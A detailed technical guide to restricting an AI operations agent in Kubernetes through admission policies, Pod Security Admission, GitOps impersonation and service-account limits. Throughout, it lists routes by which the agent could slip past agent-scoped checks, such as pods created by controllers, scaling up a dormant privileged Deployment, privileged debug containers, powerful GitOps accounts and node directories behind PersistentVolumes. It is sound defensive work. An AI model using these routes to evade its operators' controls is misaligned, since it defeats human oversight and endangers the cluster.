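```yaml
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations: ["CREATE"]
    resources: ["pods"]
matchConditions:
- name: only-agents
  expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
```

A policy that applies only to requests from the agents' group does not cover pods from a Deployment, because the ReplicaSet controller creates those pods and does not belong to the group. If an agent creates a Deployment that specifies a privileged pod, the API server skips the policy and the pod starts. Testing with a single pod would not reveal this gap, because the policy refuses a privileged pod that an agent creates directly.

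Apache YuniKorn's *User/Group handling and lookup design* shows the same problem in webhook logs. YuniKorn is a scheduler for data-processing workloads that uses the identity of each pod's submitter to enforce per-user quotas. When `minikube-user` created a pod directly, the webhook received that username and the user's groups. When the pod came from a Job, the webhook received `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller` and no information about who had created the Job. A policy can't look up the name afterwards because the stored objects don't contain it.

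When the developers then intercepted a Deployment instead of its pods, the log showed `minikube-user` again. They list seven kinds of object to intercept: Deployments, ReplicaSets, DaemonSets, StatefulSets, Jobs, CronJobs and the deprecated ReplicationControllers.

Kubernetes used to have a built-in feature called PodSecurityPolicy that tied pod rules to identity, but removed it in v1.25. Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), the proposal for PodSecurityPolicy's replacement, says that granting permission to the user was intuitive but broke controllers. If an administrator let only Jane use a policy, her Deployment could fail to produce any pods, because the ReplicaSet controller had no permission to use the policy. Someone would soon notice the missing pods, whereas a rule that restricts agents fails by letting the pod in.

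### Checking the pod template

The most direct remedy is to check the pod template while the request is still under the agent's username. If the request is rejected, the agent is told immediately, before anything in the cluster has changed. The full policy in the next section includes the CEL for this check.

The check has to cover every kind of workload, or an agent that cannot create a privileged Deployment could create a privileged Job. Kubernetes lists the same seven kinds as YuniKorn, plus PodTemplate, a stored template that custom controllers can use. `ops-agent` can write only Deployments now, but a policy that covers all eight kinds will still work if someone widens its Role.

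Some pods can still get past a template check. For example, if someone has left a privileged Deployment in `shop` at zero replicas, `ops-agent` can start its pods by scaling it up. The agent is allowed to scale Deployments, and the Scale object it sends contains no pod template for the rule to inspect. Mutating webhooks can also alter a pod after the template has passed. SUSE's *Mutating policies* warns that a mutation could allow privileged containers. If such a webhook acts on an annotation, the agent can add that annotation to a template that otherwise looks harmless.

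### Applying pod rules to the whole namespace

A rule that covers every pod in `shop`, whoever creates it, closes both gaps. Pod Security Admission, the built-in replacement for PodSecurityPolicy, works this way. The operator picks one of three levels (privileged, baseline or restricted) with a label on the namespace:

```bash
kubectl label namespace shop \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline \
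  pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn=baseline
```

The baseline level forbids privileged containers, host namespaces and `hostPath` volumes, so it covers rule 6 on the rule sheet. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, `enforce` applies only to pods, while `warn` also applies to objects that contain pod templates. If the agent submits a Deployment with a privileged container, the API server accepts the Deployment with a warning and later rejects its pods. An agent that ignores the warning may report success because the Deployment exists.

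Rejecting pods this late can also cause an outage. Under the `Recreate` update strategy, the Deployment controller deletes all the old pods before it creates new ones. If the API server then rejects the new pods, the shop is already down. A template check would have rejected the change before any pods were deleted, so `shop` should have both a template check and a pod check.

An administrator can preview the label's effect by adding `--dry-run=server` to the command, which makes the API server list existing pods that violate the new level. The server checks at most 3,000 pods, for no longer than a second. It does not check pod templates, so it would miss the privileged Deployment at zero replicas.

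Pod Security Admission can exempt usernames, but Kubernetes advises against exempting controllers such as `replicaset-controller`, because that would exempt everyone who can create the corresponding workload. Exempting a person's username covers only pods that the person, or someone impersonating them, creates directly.

The main drawback is that the levels are fixed and apply to every workload in the namespace. A log collector that needs a `hostPath` volume would have to move out of `shop`. The levels also don't restrict container images or which service account a pod may use. An operator can restrict those with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy on pods that leaves out the test for agents.

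### Stamping the requester on the template

An operator can instead copy the requester's name into the workload, where a rule on pods can read it. Apache YuniKorn does this with the annotation `yunikorn.apache.org/user.info`, part of the new user handling described in its *Release Announcement v1.2.0* (2023). When a user creates a Deployment, a mutating webhook writes their username and groups into the pod template. The controllers copy the template, including the annotation, into the ReplicaSet and then the pods. When a controller submits a pod that already has the annotation, the webhook doesn't change it.

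An annotation that identifies who submitted a workload is useful only if the agent cannot forge it. YuniKorn previously relied on a label that users set themselves, so anyone could submit work under another name and avoid a quota. According to Apache YuniKorn's *User & Group Resolution*, the webhook now accepts a preset annotation only from listed accounts and rejects any later change to it.

The list of trusted controllers is easy to get wrong. The design document proposed the regular expression `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:*`, in which `:*` means any number of colons, including none. Like a username prefix without its final colon, it also matches service accounts in any other namespace whose name begins with `kube-system`. The current default, `^system:serviceaccount:kube-system:`, fixes this, but administrators whose controllers all run as `system:kube-controller-manager` need to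 add that user to the list.

Stamping can also damage a cluster. YUNIKORN-1338, the Apache YuniKorn task that extended the annotation from pods to Deployments and other kinds, caused a bug titled "Admission controller triggers infinite recreation of ReplicaSet objects" (YUNIKORN-1627). The developers have since closed the bug.

Such a loop can start because the Deployment controller finds the current ReplicaSet by comparing its pod template with the Deployment's. If a webhook changes the template only in the ReplicaSet, the two no longer match, so the controller creates another ReplicaSet, the webhook changes that one too, and so on. Stamping could cause this for a Deployment older than the webhook, since the Deployment would have no stamp and each new ReplicaSet would get one.

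The same kind of conflict has affected other software. Reber (2021), in *Problematic Deployment creates infinite number Replicasets causing etcd to reach quota limit*, reported that an admission plugin in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, kept rewriting the image in new ReplicaSets. When a tester reproduced the problem, three successive listings of the ReplicaSets had 143, 250 and 292 lines. Reber warned that the ReplicaSets could fill etcd to its 8 GB limit and bring down the whole cluster. A Gatekeeper user, rtheis, in *ReplicaSet explosion caused by conflicting mutations*, found that mutating ReplicaSets caused no trouble when a Deployment restarted but "Big Problems" when it scaled.

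SUSE advises mutating either the lowest-level object, the pod, or the highest-level one, such as the Deployment, to avoid the loop. A reply to rtheis suggests skipping ReplicaSets that have an owner. A quota on `count/replicasets.apps` limits the damage if a loop starts anyway. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends detecting loops by logging patch requests in full and looking for a field that keeps changing back and forth. It also recommends validating the object after mutation, because another webhook may overwrite the change. Following that advice for stamping means adding a second policy that rejects an agent's template if the stamp is missing or wrong.

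Even a reliable stamp records only one requester. If Jane creates a Deployment and `ops-agent` later changes its image, a permanent stamp still has Jane's name, so a pod rule for agents will not apply. If the webhook instead updates the stamp on every edit, it changes the pod template, which replaces every pod even when the edit changed only the replica count. Recording the first owner is probably good enough for quotas. For `ops-agent`, a template check together with a namespace-wide pod rule gives better protection and is simpler. Stamping is mainly useful for rules that need both the finished pod and the requester's name.

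### Custom resources whose controllers create pods

Administrators can add new kinds of object to Kubernetes, called custom resources, and install controllers, known as "operators", that act on them. A custom resource might describe a data-processing job, from which its controller creates a set of pods. The request that creates the custom resource has the agent's name on it, but a rule for the built-in workload kinds does not apply to that resource. The pod settings may also be in any field that the resource's designers chose. Pod Security Admission's warnings also cover only built-in kinds.

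The controller then creates the pods under its own service account. Applications outside Kubernetes can also create pods under their own accounts. The YuniKorn design document mentions Apache Airflow and Livy, through which many people may submit work under one account. YuniKorn can let such an application supply the username, but it then accepts any name the application sends.

RBAC is the better control for custom resources. The Role `agent-workloads` grants no access to them, so `ops-agent` cannot create any. If the agent later needs one, the operator should check the resource's definition for fields that set pod options or name a service account, and write a rule for those fields. A namespace-wide pod rule would catch unsafe pod settings that this rule missed, if it covers the namespace where the controller creates the pods.

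### Changes that arrive through Git

With GitOps, the agent does not need to contact the API server. It commits a manifest to a Git repository, and a tool in the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, applies it. HelixML's agent now proposes its changes this way. Even a policy that checks the Deployment's pod template does not apply if it only covers requests from agents' accounts, because the tool submits the Deployment under its own account.

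That account can be very powerful. Flux binds `cluster-admin` to the two controllers that apply manifests, according to Flux's *Security Best Practices*. Argo CD's account needs as much access as the most demanding application it manages. In Argo CD's example, if one of ten applications needs administrator rights, Argo CD needs them too. Argo CD can restrict each application through objects called AppProjects, but an attacker who compromised Argo CD itself would still have its full rights.

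An agent that can commit directly to the branch the tool applies may therefore gain far more access than its Role grants. It may even be able to delete a workload by removing its manifest from Git, because both tools can prune (delete objects whose manifests are no longer in Git).

Impersonation puts limits back on these changes. In Flux, a Kustomization tells the tool which manifests to apply, and it can name a service account to impersonate:

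```yaml
apiVersion: kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/v1
kind: Kustomization
metadata:
  name: shop-changes
  namespace: agents
spec:
  serviceAccountName: ops-agent
  targetNamespace: shop
  path: ./shop
  prune: false
  interval: 10m
  sourceRef:
    kind: GitRepository
    name: agent-changes
```

Flux looks for the account in the Kustomization's namespace, so it applies these manifests as `system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent`. When a client impersonates a service account without specifying groups, the API server adds the account's usual groups. The agent's Role and all the admission rules for agents then apply again.

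If a Kustomization doesn't name a service account, Flux uses the one set by its `--default-service-account` flag. Without that flag, it uses its own permissions. The Flux project recommends a default account with no permissions, so that requests are refused when someone forgets to name an account.

According to Argo CD's *app sync using impersonation*, impersonation is off by default, and an administrator can turn it on only for the whole installation. Argo CD also needs permission to impersonate service accounts, which Red Hat lists as missing from its packaged version in a known issue. Argo CD chooses the account by destination cluster and namespace, so within one AppProject, Jane's commits and the agent's both reach `shop` under the same account. The operator can apply the agent rules to that account, which also restricts Jane's commits, or put the agent's manifests in a separate AppProject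 with a different account for `shop`.

Neither tool passes the commit's author to admission, so any rule about who wrote a change has to be enforced in the repository. Whoever makes a Git commit can put any name in the author field, so the hosting service should instead check the account that the agent uses to push or open a pull request. That account should not have permission to push to the branch that the tool applies, or to approve its own changes.

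Reviewers or automated checks should reject agent changes outside the shop's directory. Changes to Kustomizations, Argo CD Applications and AppProjects need particular care, because they can select a different service account. Checks on pod settings should run on the final manifests, because a one-line change to a Helm chart's values file can turn on a privileged container without an edit to the template. Reviewers have to treat a deleted file as a deleted workload wherever pruning is on.

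### Limiting the pod's own service account

When code in one of the agent's pods calls the API server, the request also lacks the agent's name. A Deployment that runs as `shop-deployer` could edit RoleBindings on the agent's behalf this way. Pod Security Admission would not prevent those edits, because such a pod can fully meet the restricted level. A stamp on the pod would not help either, because the pod's requests do not include it.

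PodSecurityPolicy had a related weakness. It admitted a pod if either the user or the pod's service account had permission to use a suitable policy (Kubernetes, 2022). A user without that permission could therefore get a pod admitted by choosing a service account that had it.

The agent rules do not apply to requests from the pod's account, so that account must have no permission that would be dangerous for the agent to have. The pod cannot run as `ops-agent` to stay under the same rules, because a pod can use only service accounts in its own namespace. The simplest safe choice is an account with no API permissions. Most web services never call the API server, so they don't need any. The operator can create an account called `shop-web`, bind no roles to it and require every pod template from the agent to name it.

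The rule should list the permitted accounts. If it listed forbidden ones, the agent could use any new account that someone later added to `shop`. Pods from templates that name no account run as `default`, so the operator must either refuse those templates or make sure that `default` has no permissions.

Kubernetes recommends setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` to avoid giving tokens to pods automatically. Setting it on the service account does not stop an agent from giving its pods the token, because a pod's own setting overrides the service account's and the agent writes the pod's setting.

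The rule must check the account name on every update to the template, even if the agent did not change the name. Otherwise, the agent could put its own image into an existing Deployment that runs as `shop-deployer`. The rule will also block harmless edits to that Deployment, which is another reason to move it out of `shop`.

An approved account may gain permissions later, when someone binds a new role to it. An administrator can list what it may do:

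```bash
kubectl auth can-i --list -n shop \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:shop:shop-web
```

The output includes a few basic permissions that every authenticated account has, such as checking what it is allowed to do. It covers only one namespace, so the administrator should repeat the command for `payments` and any other sensitive namespace. Some cloud providers let administrators attach cloud permissions to a service account, such as access to a storage bucket. `kubectl auth can-i` does not show those, so the administrator has to check them with the provider's tools.

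## Blocking dangerous pods with ValidatingAdmissionPolicy

One ValidatingAdmissionPolicy (VAP) can enforce rules 6 and 7 on the rule sheet, which stop `ops-agent` from creating pods that give access to the node and from running pods under unapproved service accounts. The policy contains the checks, but it takes effect only after an administrator creates a separate object called a binding. The binding can also point to a parameter object, such as a ConfigMap (a Kubernetes object for storing settings) that lists allowed names.

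### How the API server evaluates a policy

In the validating phase, the API server does the following for each policy and binding:

1. It compares the request with the policy's `matchConstraints`, which list operations and kinds of resource. If the request doesn't fit, the policy doesn't apply.
2. It compares the request with the binding's `matchResources`, which can limit the policy to certain namespaces, for example. A binding can narrow the policy's constraints but not widen them.
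3. It evaluates the match conditions, such as the test for the agents' group, and skips the policy if any of them is false.
4. It evaluates the validations. If they are all true, the request passes.
5. If a validation is false, it takes the actions that the binding lists. `Deny` refuses the request, `Warn` sends the client a warning, and `Audit` adds the violation to the audit log.

A request must pass under every binding that matches it, so one binding can't grant an exception to another. Suppose a cluster-wide binding allows only the service account `shop-web`, and a binding for the `shop` namespace allows both `shop-web` and `shop-batch`. A pod in `shop` that runs as `shop-batch` still fails because the cluster-wide binding applies there too. To allow the pod, the administrator would have to exclude `shop` from the cluster-wide binding.

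Match conditions and validations are CEL expressions, each of which produces a single value. They can use these variables:

| Variable | Contents |
|---|---|
| `object` | The object in the request, after mutation; null on DELETE |
| `oldObject` | The stored version; null on CREATE |
| `request` | The operation, the resource and the requester's identity |
| `params` | The parameter object from the binding; null if there is none |
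| `namespaceObject` | The Namespace that contains the object, with its labels; null for cluster-wide objects |
| `authorizer` | A way to ask whether the requester has a given permission |

A policy can't look up any other object in the cluster. CEL has no assignment, but a policy can name an expression under `variables` and reuse its result. The API server computes each variable only when an expression first uses it. Match conditions can't use these variables because they run before the rest of the policy.

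### Three container lists, and the gap for `kubectl debug`

Kubernetes published an example policy with v1.36 that is a good starting point and bans privileged containers in every namespace except `kube-system`. The API server loads this example from a file on disk, so its name ends in `.static.k8s.io`. A policy created through the API needs a different name because Kubernetes reserves that suffix for policies loaded from disk.

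The example gathers containers from three lists in the pod spec: ordinary containers, which run the workload; init containers, which usually run before them to prepare something; and ephemeral containers, which join a running pod for debugging. Each container has its own security settings, so if a policy checked only the ordinary ones, an agent could put a privileged container in the init list. That container could change files on the node and exit before the shop's own container started. An older example that Kubernetes published in 2023 to require read-only filesystems has this gap.

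The v1.36 example has a different gap. Its expression covers ephemeral containers, but its match constraints list only `pods`. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-277* (2019), a client can't include an ephemeral container when it creates a pod. It must add the container later through the `pods/ephemeralcontainers` subresource, as `kubectl debug` does when it adds a container to an existing pod. Kubernetes' *NamedRuleWithOperations* explains that `pods` in a match rule means only pods, and that even `*` leaves out subresources. The API server therefore skips the example policy when someone adds a privileged debug container.

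The policy does run on later updates to the pod itself. Since nobody can remove an ephemeral container, the policy would then reject harmless changes, such as a new label, until someone replaced the pod.

Adding `pods/ephemeralcontainers` to the list closes the gap. The same expressions work there because admission receives the whole pod. An early version of the feature sent only the ephemeral containers, but its developers changed this because it made admission control harder, according to Kubernetes' *Switch alpha Pod ephemeralcontainers API to use Pod kind*. The wildcard `pods/*` would be a mistake because it also covers subresources such as `pods/eviction`, whose objects have no pod spec, so the expressions would fail on them.

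`kubectl debug node/worker-3` works differently. It creates a new pod that mounts the node's filesystem, so rules on ordinary pods apply to it.

### Building the policy

The YAML blocks below, up to the binding, join in order to form one policy. It begins with the kinds of object to check:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-pod-safety
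spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      resources:
      - pods
      - pods/ephemeralcontainers
      - podtemplates
      - replicationcontrollers
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      resources: ["cronjobs", "jobs"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
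      resources: ["daemonsets", "deployments", "replicasets", "statefulsets"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
```

The list covers pods and the eight kinds of object that contain a pod template. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server refuses a request if it can't evaluate the policy. The rules leave out DELETE requests, so `object` is never null.

The rules name only version `v1` of each API. By default, if a client uses another version of the same resource, the API server converts the object to `v1` before checking it. According to Kubernetes' *MatchResources*, setting `matchPolicy: Exact` would let requests in other versions skip the policy. *MatchResources* also warns against selecting objects by label in a policy that users might want to avoid, since they can set the labels themselves.

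The next block selects the agents' requests and finds the containers:

```yaml
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
  variables:
  - name: podSpec
    expression: >-
      object.kind == 'Pod' ? object.spec :
      object.kind == 'PodTemplate' ? object.template.spec :
      object.kind == 'CronJob' ? object.spec.jobTemplate.spec.template.spec :
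      object.spec.template.spec
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      variables.podSpec.containers +
      (has(variables.podSpec.initContainers) ?
      variables.podSpec.initContainers : []) +
      (has(variables.podSpec.ephemeralContainers) ?
      variables.podSpec.ephemeralContainers : [])
```

In CEL, `a ? b : c` means b if a is true and c otherwise. The variable `podSpec` uses this to find the pod description, whose location depends on the kind of object. In a Pod, it is directly under `spec`. In a Deployment, it is inside a template. In a CronJob, which creates Jobs on a schedule, it is two levels further down, because the CronJob contains a Job template, which in turn contains a pod template. Later expressions can use `podSpec` regardless of the kind of object.

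The variable `containers` joins the three lists. Most pods have no init containers, so the stored object has no `initContainers` field, and CEL reports an error if an expression reads a missing field. The expression therefore uses `has()` to test whether the field exists and substitutes an empty list if it doesn't. Without this test, the policy would reject every pod that has no init containers. Under `failurePolicy: Ignore`, the result would be worse, because the error would let through any privileged pod without init containers.

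When a policy joins two container lists with `+`, an entry in the second list replaces any entry in the first with the same key, according to Kubernetes' *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*. For containers, the key is the name. An agent can't use this to hide a privileged container behind a harmless init container of the same name, because the API server rejects pods with duplicate container names before it runs any validating policy.

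The first two validations check the containers' security settings:

```yaml
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
      !has(c.securityContext) ||
      !has(c.securityContext.privileged) ||
      !c.securityContext.privileged)
    message: "agents may not create privileged containers"
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
      !has(c.securityContext) ||
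      !has(c.securityContext.capabilities) ||
      !has(c.securityContext.capabilities.add) ||
      c.securityContext.capabilities.add.all(x, x == 'NET_BIND_SERVICE'))
    message: "agents may not add Linux capabilities except NET_BIND_SERVICE"
```

`all` is true if its condition holds for every item `c` in the list. A container passes the `privileged` check if it has no `securityContext`, if its `securityContext` has no `privileged` field, or if that field is false. `||` means "or", and CEL stops at the first part that is true, so it never reads a field that `has()` has shown is missing. Every level needs its own test because `has(c.securityContext.privileged)` causes an error if `securityContext` is missing.

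Linux capabilities divide the powers of the root user into separate permissions. One of them, `SYS_ADMIN`, covers so much that a container with it may be able to take over the node. The policy rejects pods that add any capability except `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, which lets a program listen on a port below 1024. Well-secured web server containers often drop all capabilities and add back only this one, so a total ban would block a safe configuration.

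Two more validations cover settings that apply to the whole pod:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      (!has(variables.podSpec.hostNetwork) || !variables.podSpec.hostNetwork) &&
      (!has(variables.podSpec.hostPID) || !variables.podSpec.hostPID) &&
      (!has(variables.podSpec.hostIPC) || !variables.podSpec.hostIPC)
    message: "agents may not use the node's network, process or IPC namespace"
  - expression: >-
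      !has(variables.podSpec.volumes) ||
      variables.podSpec.volumes.all(v, !has(v.hostPath))
    message: "agents may not mount directories from the node"
```

The namespaces here are Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces and normally give each pod its own view of the system. With `hostNetwork`, a pod uses the node's network interfaces and can reach services that listen only on the node itself. With `hostPID`, it can see all the node's processes, and with `hostIPC`, it can use the node's shared memory. `&&` means "and", so all three must be off. The last expression disallows any volume with a `hostPath` field, whatever the directory.

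The policy ends with the list of service accounts:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      has(variables.podSpec.serviceAccountName) &&
      variables.podSpec.serviceAccountName in ['shop-web']
    message: "set serviceAccountName to shop-web"
```

Here a missing field fails the check, because a pod that names no account runs as `default`. The policy needs to check only `serviceAccountName`, because if that field is empty, the API server fills it with the value of the older `serviceAccount` field. The rule also stops an agent from adding a debug container to a pod that runs as `shop-deployer`, because admission receives the whole pod when someone adds an ephemeral container.

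This binding puts the policy into force:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-pod-safety
spec:
  policyName: agent-pod-safety
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The binding has no `matchResources`, so the policy applies to the agents in every namespace and doesn't depend on anyone labelling a namespace correctly. Existing objects keep running. If one breaks the rules, the API server rejects the agent's next edit to it unless that edit fixes the problem.

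### Moving the list of accounts into a parameter

One account name fits easily in the expression. A longer list, or one that differs between namespaces, is easier to maintain in a ConfigMap. The policy then needs a `paramKind`, and the validation reads the list from `params`:

```yaml
  paramKind:
    apiVersion: v1
    kind: ConfigMap
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(variables.podSpec.serviceAccountName) &&
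      variables.podSpec.serviceAccountName in params.data.accounts.split(',')
    message: "this service account is not on the allowed list"
```

The binding says which ConfigMap to use:

```yaml
  paramRef:
    name: agent-service-accounts
    namespace: policy-settings
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
```

If the ConfigMap is missing, `Deny` triggers the failure policy, which is set here to refuse the request. `Allow` would let anyone able to delete the ConfigMap disable the whole policy.

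Without the `namespace` line, the API server looks for the ConfigMap in the namespace of the request. This lets each namespace have its own list, but an operations agent may well have permission to edit ConfigMaps in `shop`, and it could then approve any service account for itself. The list should therefore be in a namespace where no agent can write. Policies that the API server loads from disk can't use parameters, so they need the list in the expression.

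### Type checking and cost limits

When an administrator saves a policy, Kubernetes rejects it if an expression has a syntax error. It also compares the expressions with the fields of each matching kind of object, but only reports what it finds. A policy that reads `object.replicas` instead of `object.spec.replicas` goes into force with a warning in its status, and the expression then fails whenever it runs. This command shows the warnings:

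```bash
kubectl get validatingadmissionpolicy agent-pod-safety \
  -o jsonpath='{.status.typeChecking}'
```

One reason the Kubernetes project gives for not enforcing the result is that clusters run different versions. For example, when ephemeral containers were new, a policy that mentioned them had to work on API servers with and without that field.

The checker also skips rules that contain a wildcard, ignores custom resources, and covers at most ten kinds of object, of which `agent-pod-safety` uses nine. A policy for several kinds can also produce warnings about branches that never run, such as one that reads `spec.template`, which a Pod doesn't have. Three separate policies, one for each main path to the pod description, would produce fewer of these warnings, but an administrator could bind two of them and forget the third. Kubescape, the project behind the 2023 example, put its expressions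 in one policy to avoid that.

Kubernetes also limits how much computation a policy may use, so that a demanding expression can't slow down the API server. Kubernetes' *cel* (2024) gives the limit as 1,000,000 cost units for one expression (roughly 0.1 seconds) and 10,000,000 for all the expressions under one binding (roughly a second). A named variable counts only once, however many expressions use it. If a policy exceeds a limit, the failure policy determines what happens to the request. Under `Ignore`, an agent might get a dangerous pod admitted by making the object so large that the check exceeds the limit.

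The expressions in `agent-pod-safety` loop over short lists and should stay far below these limits. Calls to `authorizer` count much more heavily toward them. According to a Kubernetes bug report, each call should count as 350,000 units, so an expression can make two of them but not three. The report found that the API server wasn't counting them this way at the time, so administrators should retest older policies that make several such calls.

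### Host directories behind a PersistentVolume

The `hostPath` rule misses a node directory that a pod mounts through a PersistentVolumeClaim. If an administrator created a PersistentVolume for a backup job that points to `/` on a node, and a claim in `shop` uses that volume, `ops-agent` can mount the claim in a Deployment and pass every validation. The policy can't detect this because it can't look up the claim or the volume.

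Withholding permission to create PersistentVolumes does not help with volumes that already exist. An administrator can list them:

```bash
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns=\
NAME:.metadata.name,\
HOSTPATH:.spec.hostPath.path,\
LOCAL:.spec.local.path,\
NAMESPACE:.spec.claimRef.namespace,\
CLAIM:.spec.claimRef.name
```

The `LOCAL` column shows local volumes, which also use a path on the node. Any volume with a path in either column and a claim in `shop` needs review. If the agent is allowed to create claims, unclaimed volumes with a path in either column also need review, because a claim can specify a volume by name.

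A small separate policy can prevent new ones:

```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["persistentvolumes"]
  validations:
  - expression: "!has(object.spec.hostPath) && !has(object.spec.local)"
    message: "persistent volumes may not use directories on a node"
```

The rule only needs to match CREATE requests, because Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to a volume's type or path after creation. It should apply to all users, since the agent can use a volume that someone else created. A namespace selector in the binding would not narrow the rule, because PersistentVolumes don't belong to a namespace and the selector never excludes them. Some clusters, especially small ones, run a provisioner that creates volumes on demand from directories on the node for ordinary storage. The policy has to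 exempt the provisioner's service account, and the administrator should check that users can't choose the path of the volumes it creates.

### Comparison with the Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* lists the fields that Pod Security Admission checks at the Baseline and Restricted levels:

| Setting | `agent-pod-safety` | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged containers, host namespaces, `hostPath` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
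| Added capabilities | Allows `NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Allows 13 | Allows `NET_BIND_SERVICE`; containers must drop all others |
| Ports on the node | No check | Refuses, or allows a known list | Same as Baseline |
| Windows HostProcess containers | Refuses, through the `hostNetwork` rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| Seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, `/proc` and kernel settings | No check | Refuses unsafe values | Same, and requires a seccomp profile |
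| Running as root, gaining privileges | No check | No check | Refuses |
| Node directory through a claim | No check | No check | No check |
| Service account | Allowed list | No check | No check |

Baseline protects the node better than `agent-pod-safety`, mainly because it covers seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux. These Linux features restrict what a process may do, and turning them off makes it easier to break out of a container. `agent-pod-safety` has no specific rule for HostProcess containers, which have privileged access to a Windows node, but it still blocks them because it rejects pods that set `hostNetwork` to true, which Kubernetes requires for HostProcess containers.

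An administrator could write all these checks in CEL, but someone would then have to keep them up to date. Since v1.34, for example, Baseline has prohibited a pod field that can redirect the kubelet's health-check requests from the container to another address. Kubernetes' *KEP-4940* describes how an attacker could use this field to make a node contact internal services. Namespaces that follow the latest version of the standard got this rule with the upgrade, but someone has to add it to a handwritten policy.

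Pod Security Admission is therefore enough if the only aim is to keep pods in `shop` away from the node, every workload there can meet the same level, and none of the namespace's service accounts has dangerous permissions. It still depends on a namespace label, and Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* warns that anyone who can update the namespace can remove that label, though `ops-agent` doesn't have permission to do so.

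The agent policy adds the list of service accounts and refuses an unsafe Deployment before it replaces any running pods. It can also be stricter with agents than with people, which matters most for debugging. When Kubernetes was designing ephemeral containers, some users wanted these containers to have more privileges than ordinary ones because people would use them to find faults, while others wanted them to have no custom security settings. Kubernetes left the choice to admission control. Pod Security Admission applies the same limits to every container, and a user complains in *Design compatibility between `kubectl debug` and Pod Security Standards* that this makes the two features work badly together. In a namespace without an enforced Pod Security level, `agent-pod-safety` lets an engineer add a privileged debug container but refuses one from an agent.

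For `shop`, the best arrangement is to enforce Baseline on the namespace and bind `agent-pod-safety` as well. That leaves the service accounts of pods that controllers create, which neither of them checks. A copy of the service account rule can cover these if it omits the match condition and lists only `pods` and `pods/ephemeralcontainers`. Its binding should apply only to `shop`:

```yaml
  matchResources:
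    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: shop
```

Kubernetes sets this label and protects it from changes, so nobody can take `shop` out of the rule by editing labels. Every pod in the namespace, including pods that people create, must use an approved account, so the allowed list has to include the accounts of any other workloads that remain there.

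## Protecting namespaces and confining changes to labelled ones

`agent-pod-safety` limits what `ops-agent` can run, but not where it can write or what it can remove, which rules 4, 5 and 8 on the rule sheet cover. For rules 4 and 5, the admission policies are a second check after the agent's Role. Only admission control enforces rule 8, the ban on scaling to zero.

Each policy below needs a binding like the one for `agent-pod-safety`, with `validationActions: [Deny]` and no `matchResources`.

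### Refusing to delete a namespace

Because `object` is null on DELETE, a rule that reads `object.metadata.labels` causes an error on every deletion. The agent then can't delete anything the rule covers under `failurePolicy: Fail`, but can delete all of it, including `payments`, under `Ignore`.

`namespaceObject` is null too, because a Namespace is itself cluster-scoped. The policy therefore has to read the labels on `payments` from `oldObject`, the stored version:

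```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-protected-namespaces
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "namespaces/status", "namespaces/finalize"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
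    expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !has(oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
      !('example.com/protected' in oldObject.metadata.labels) ||
      oldObject.metadata.labels['example.com/protected'] != 'true'
    message: "agents may not change or delete a protected namespace"
```

The policy also covers UPDATE because otherwise the agent could remove the label in one request and delete the namespace in the next. When the agent tries to remove the label, `oldObject` still has it, so the API server refuses that request.

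Putting `example.com/protected: "true"` in the binding's `namespaceSelector` and having the policy refuse everything would block deletion but not relabelling. When the request concerns a Namespace, the API server compares the selector with that Namespace's own labels, and on an UPDATE it uses the new ones. An update that removes the label would therefore not match the binding, and the API server would skip the policy.

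Label values are case-sensitive, so a policy that matches `example.com/protected=true` does not protect a namespace labelled `example.com/protected=True`. Kubernetes' built-in NamespaceLifecycle controller blocks deletion of only `default`, `kube-system` and `kube-public`.

### What else a deletion removes

Rules on individual objects can't replace a rule on the namespace. Suppose a policy forbids agents to delete Deployments, but the agent may delete the namespace that contains them. The API server checks one request, the deletion of the Namespace, and admits it. The namespace controller then deletes the contents in requests of its own, and a policy that tests for the agents' group skips them. Other deletions spread in similar ways:

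| The agent deletes | What else disappears | Requester in the later deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A Namespace | Everything in it | `namespace-controller` in `kube-system` |
| A Deployment | Its ReplicaSets and pods | `generic-garbage-collector` in `kube-system` |
| A custom resource definition | Every object of that kind, in all namespaces | None, because admission doesn't run |
| Many objects in one `deletecollection` request | Nothing further | The agent, once for each object |

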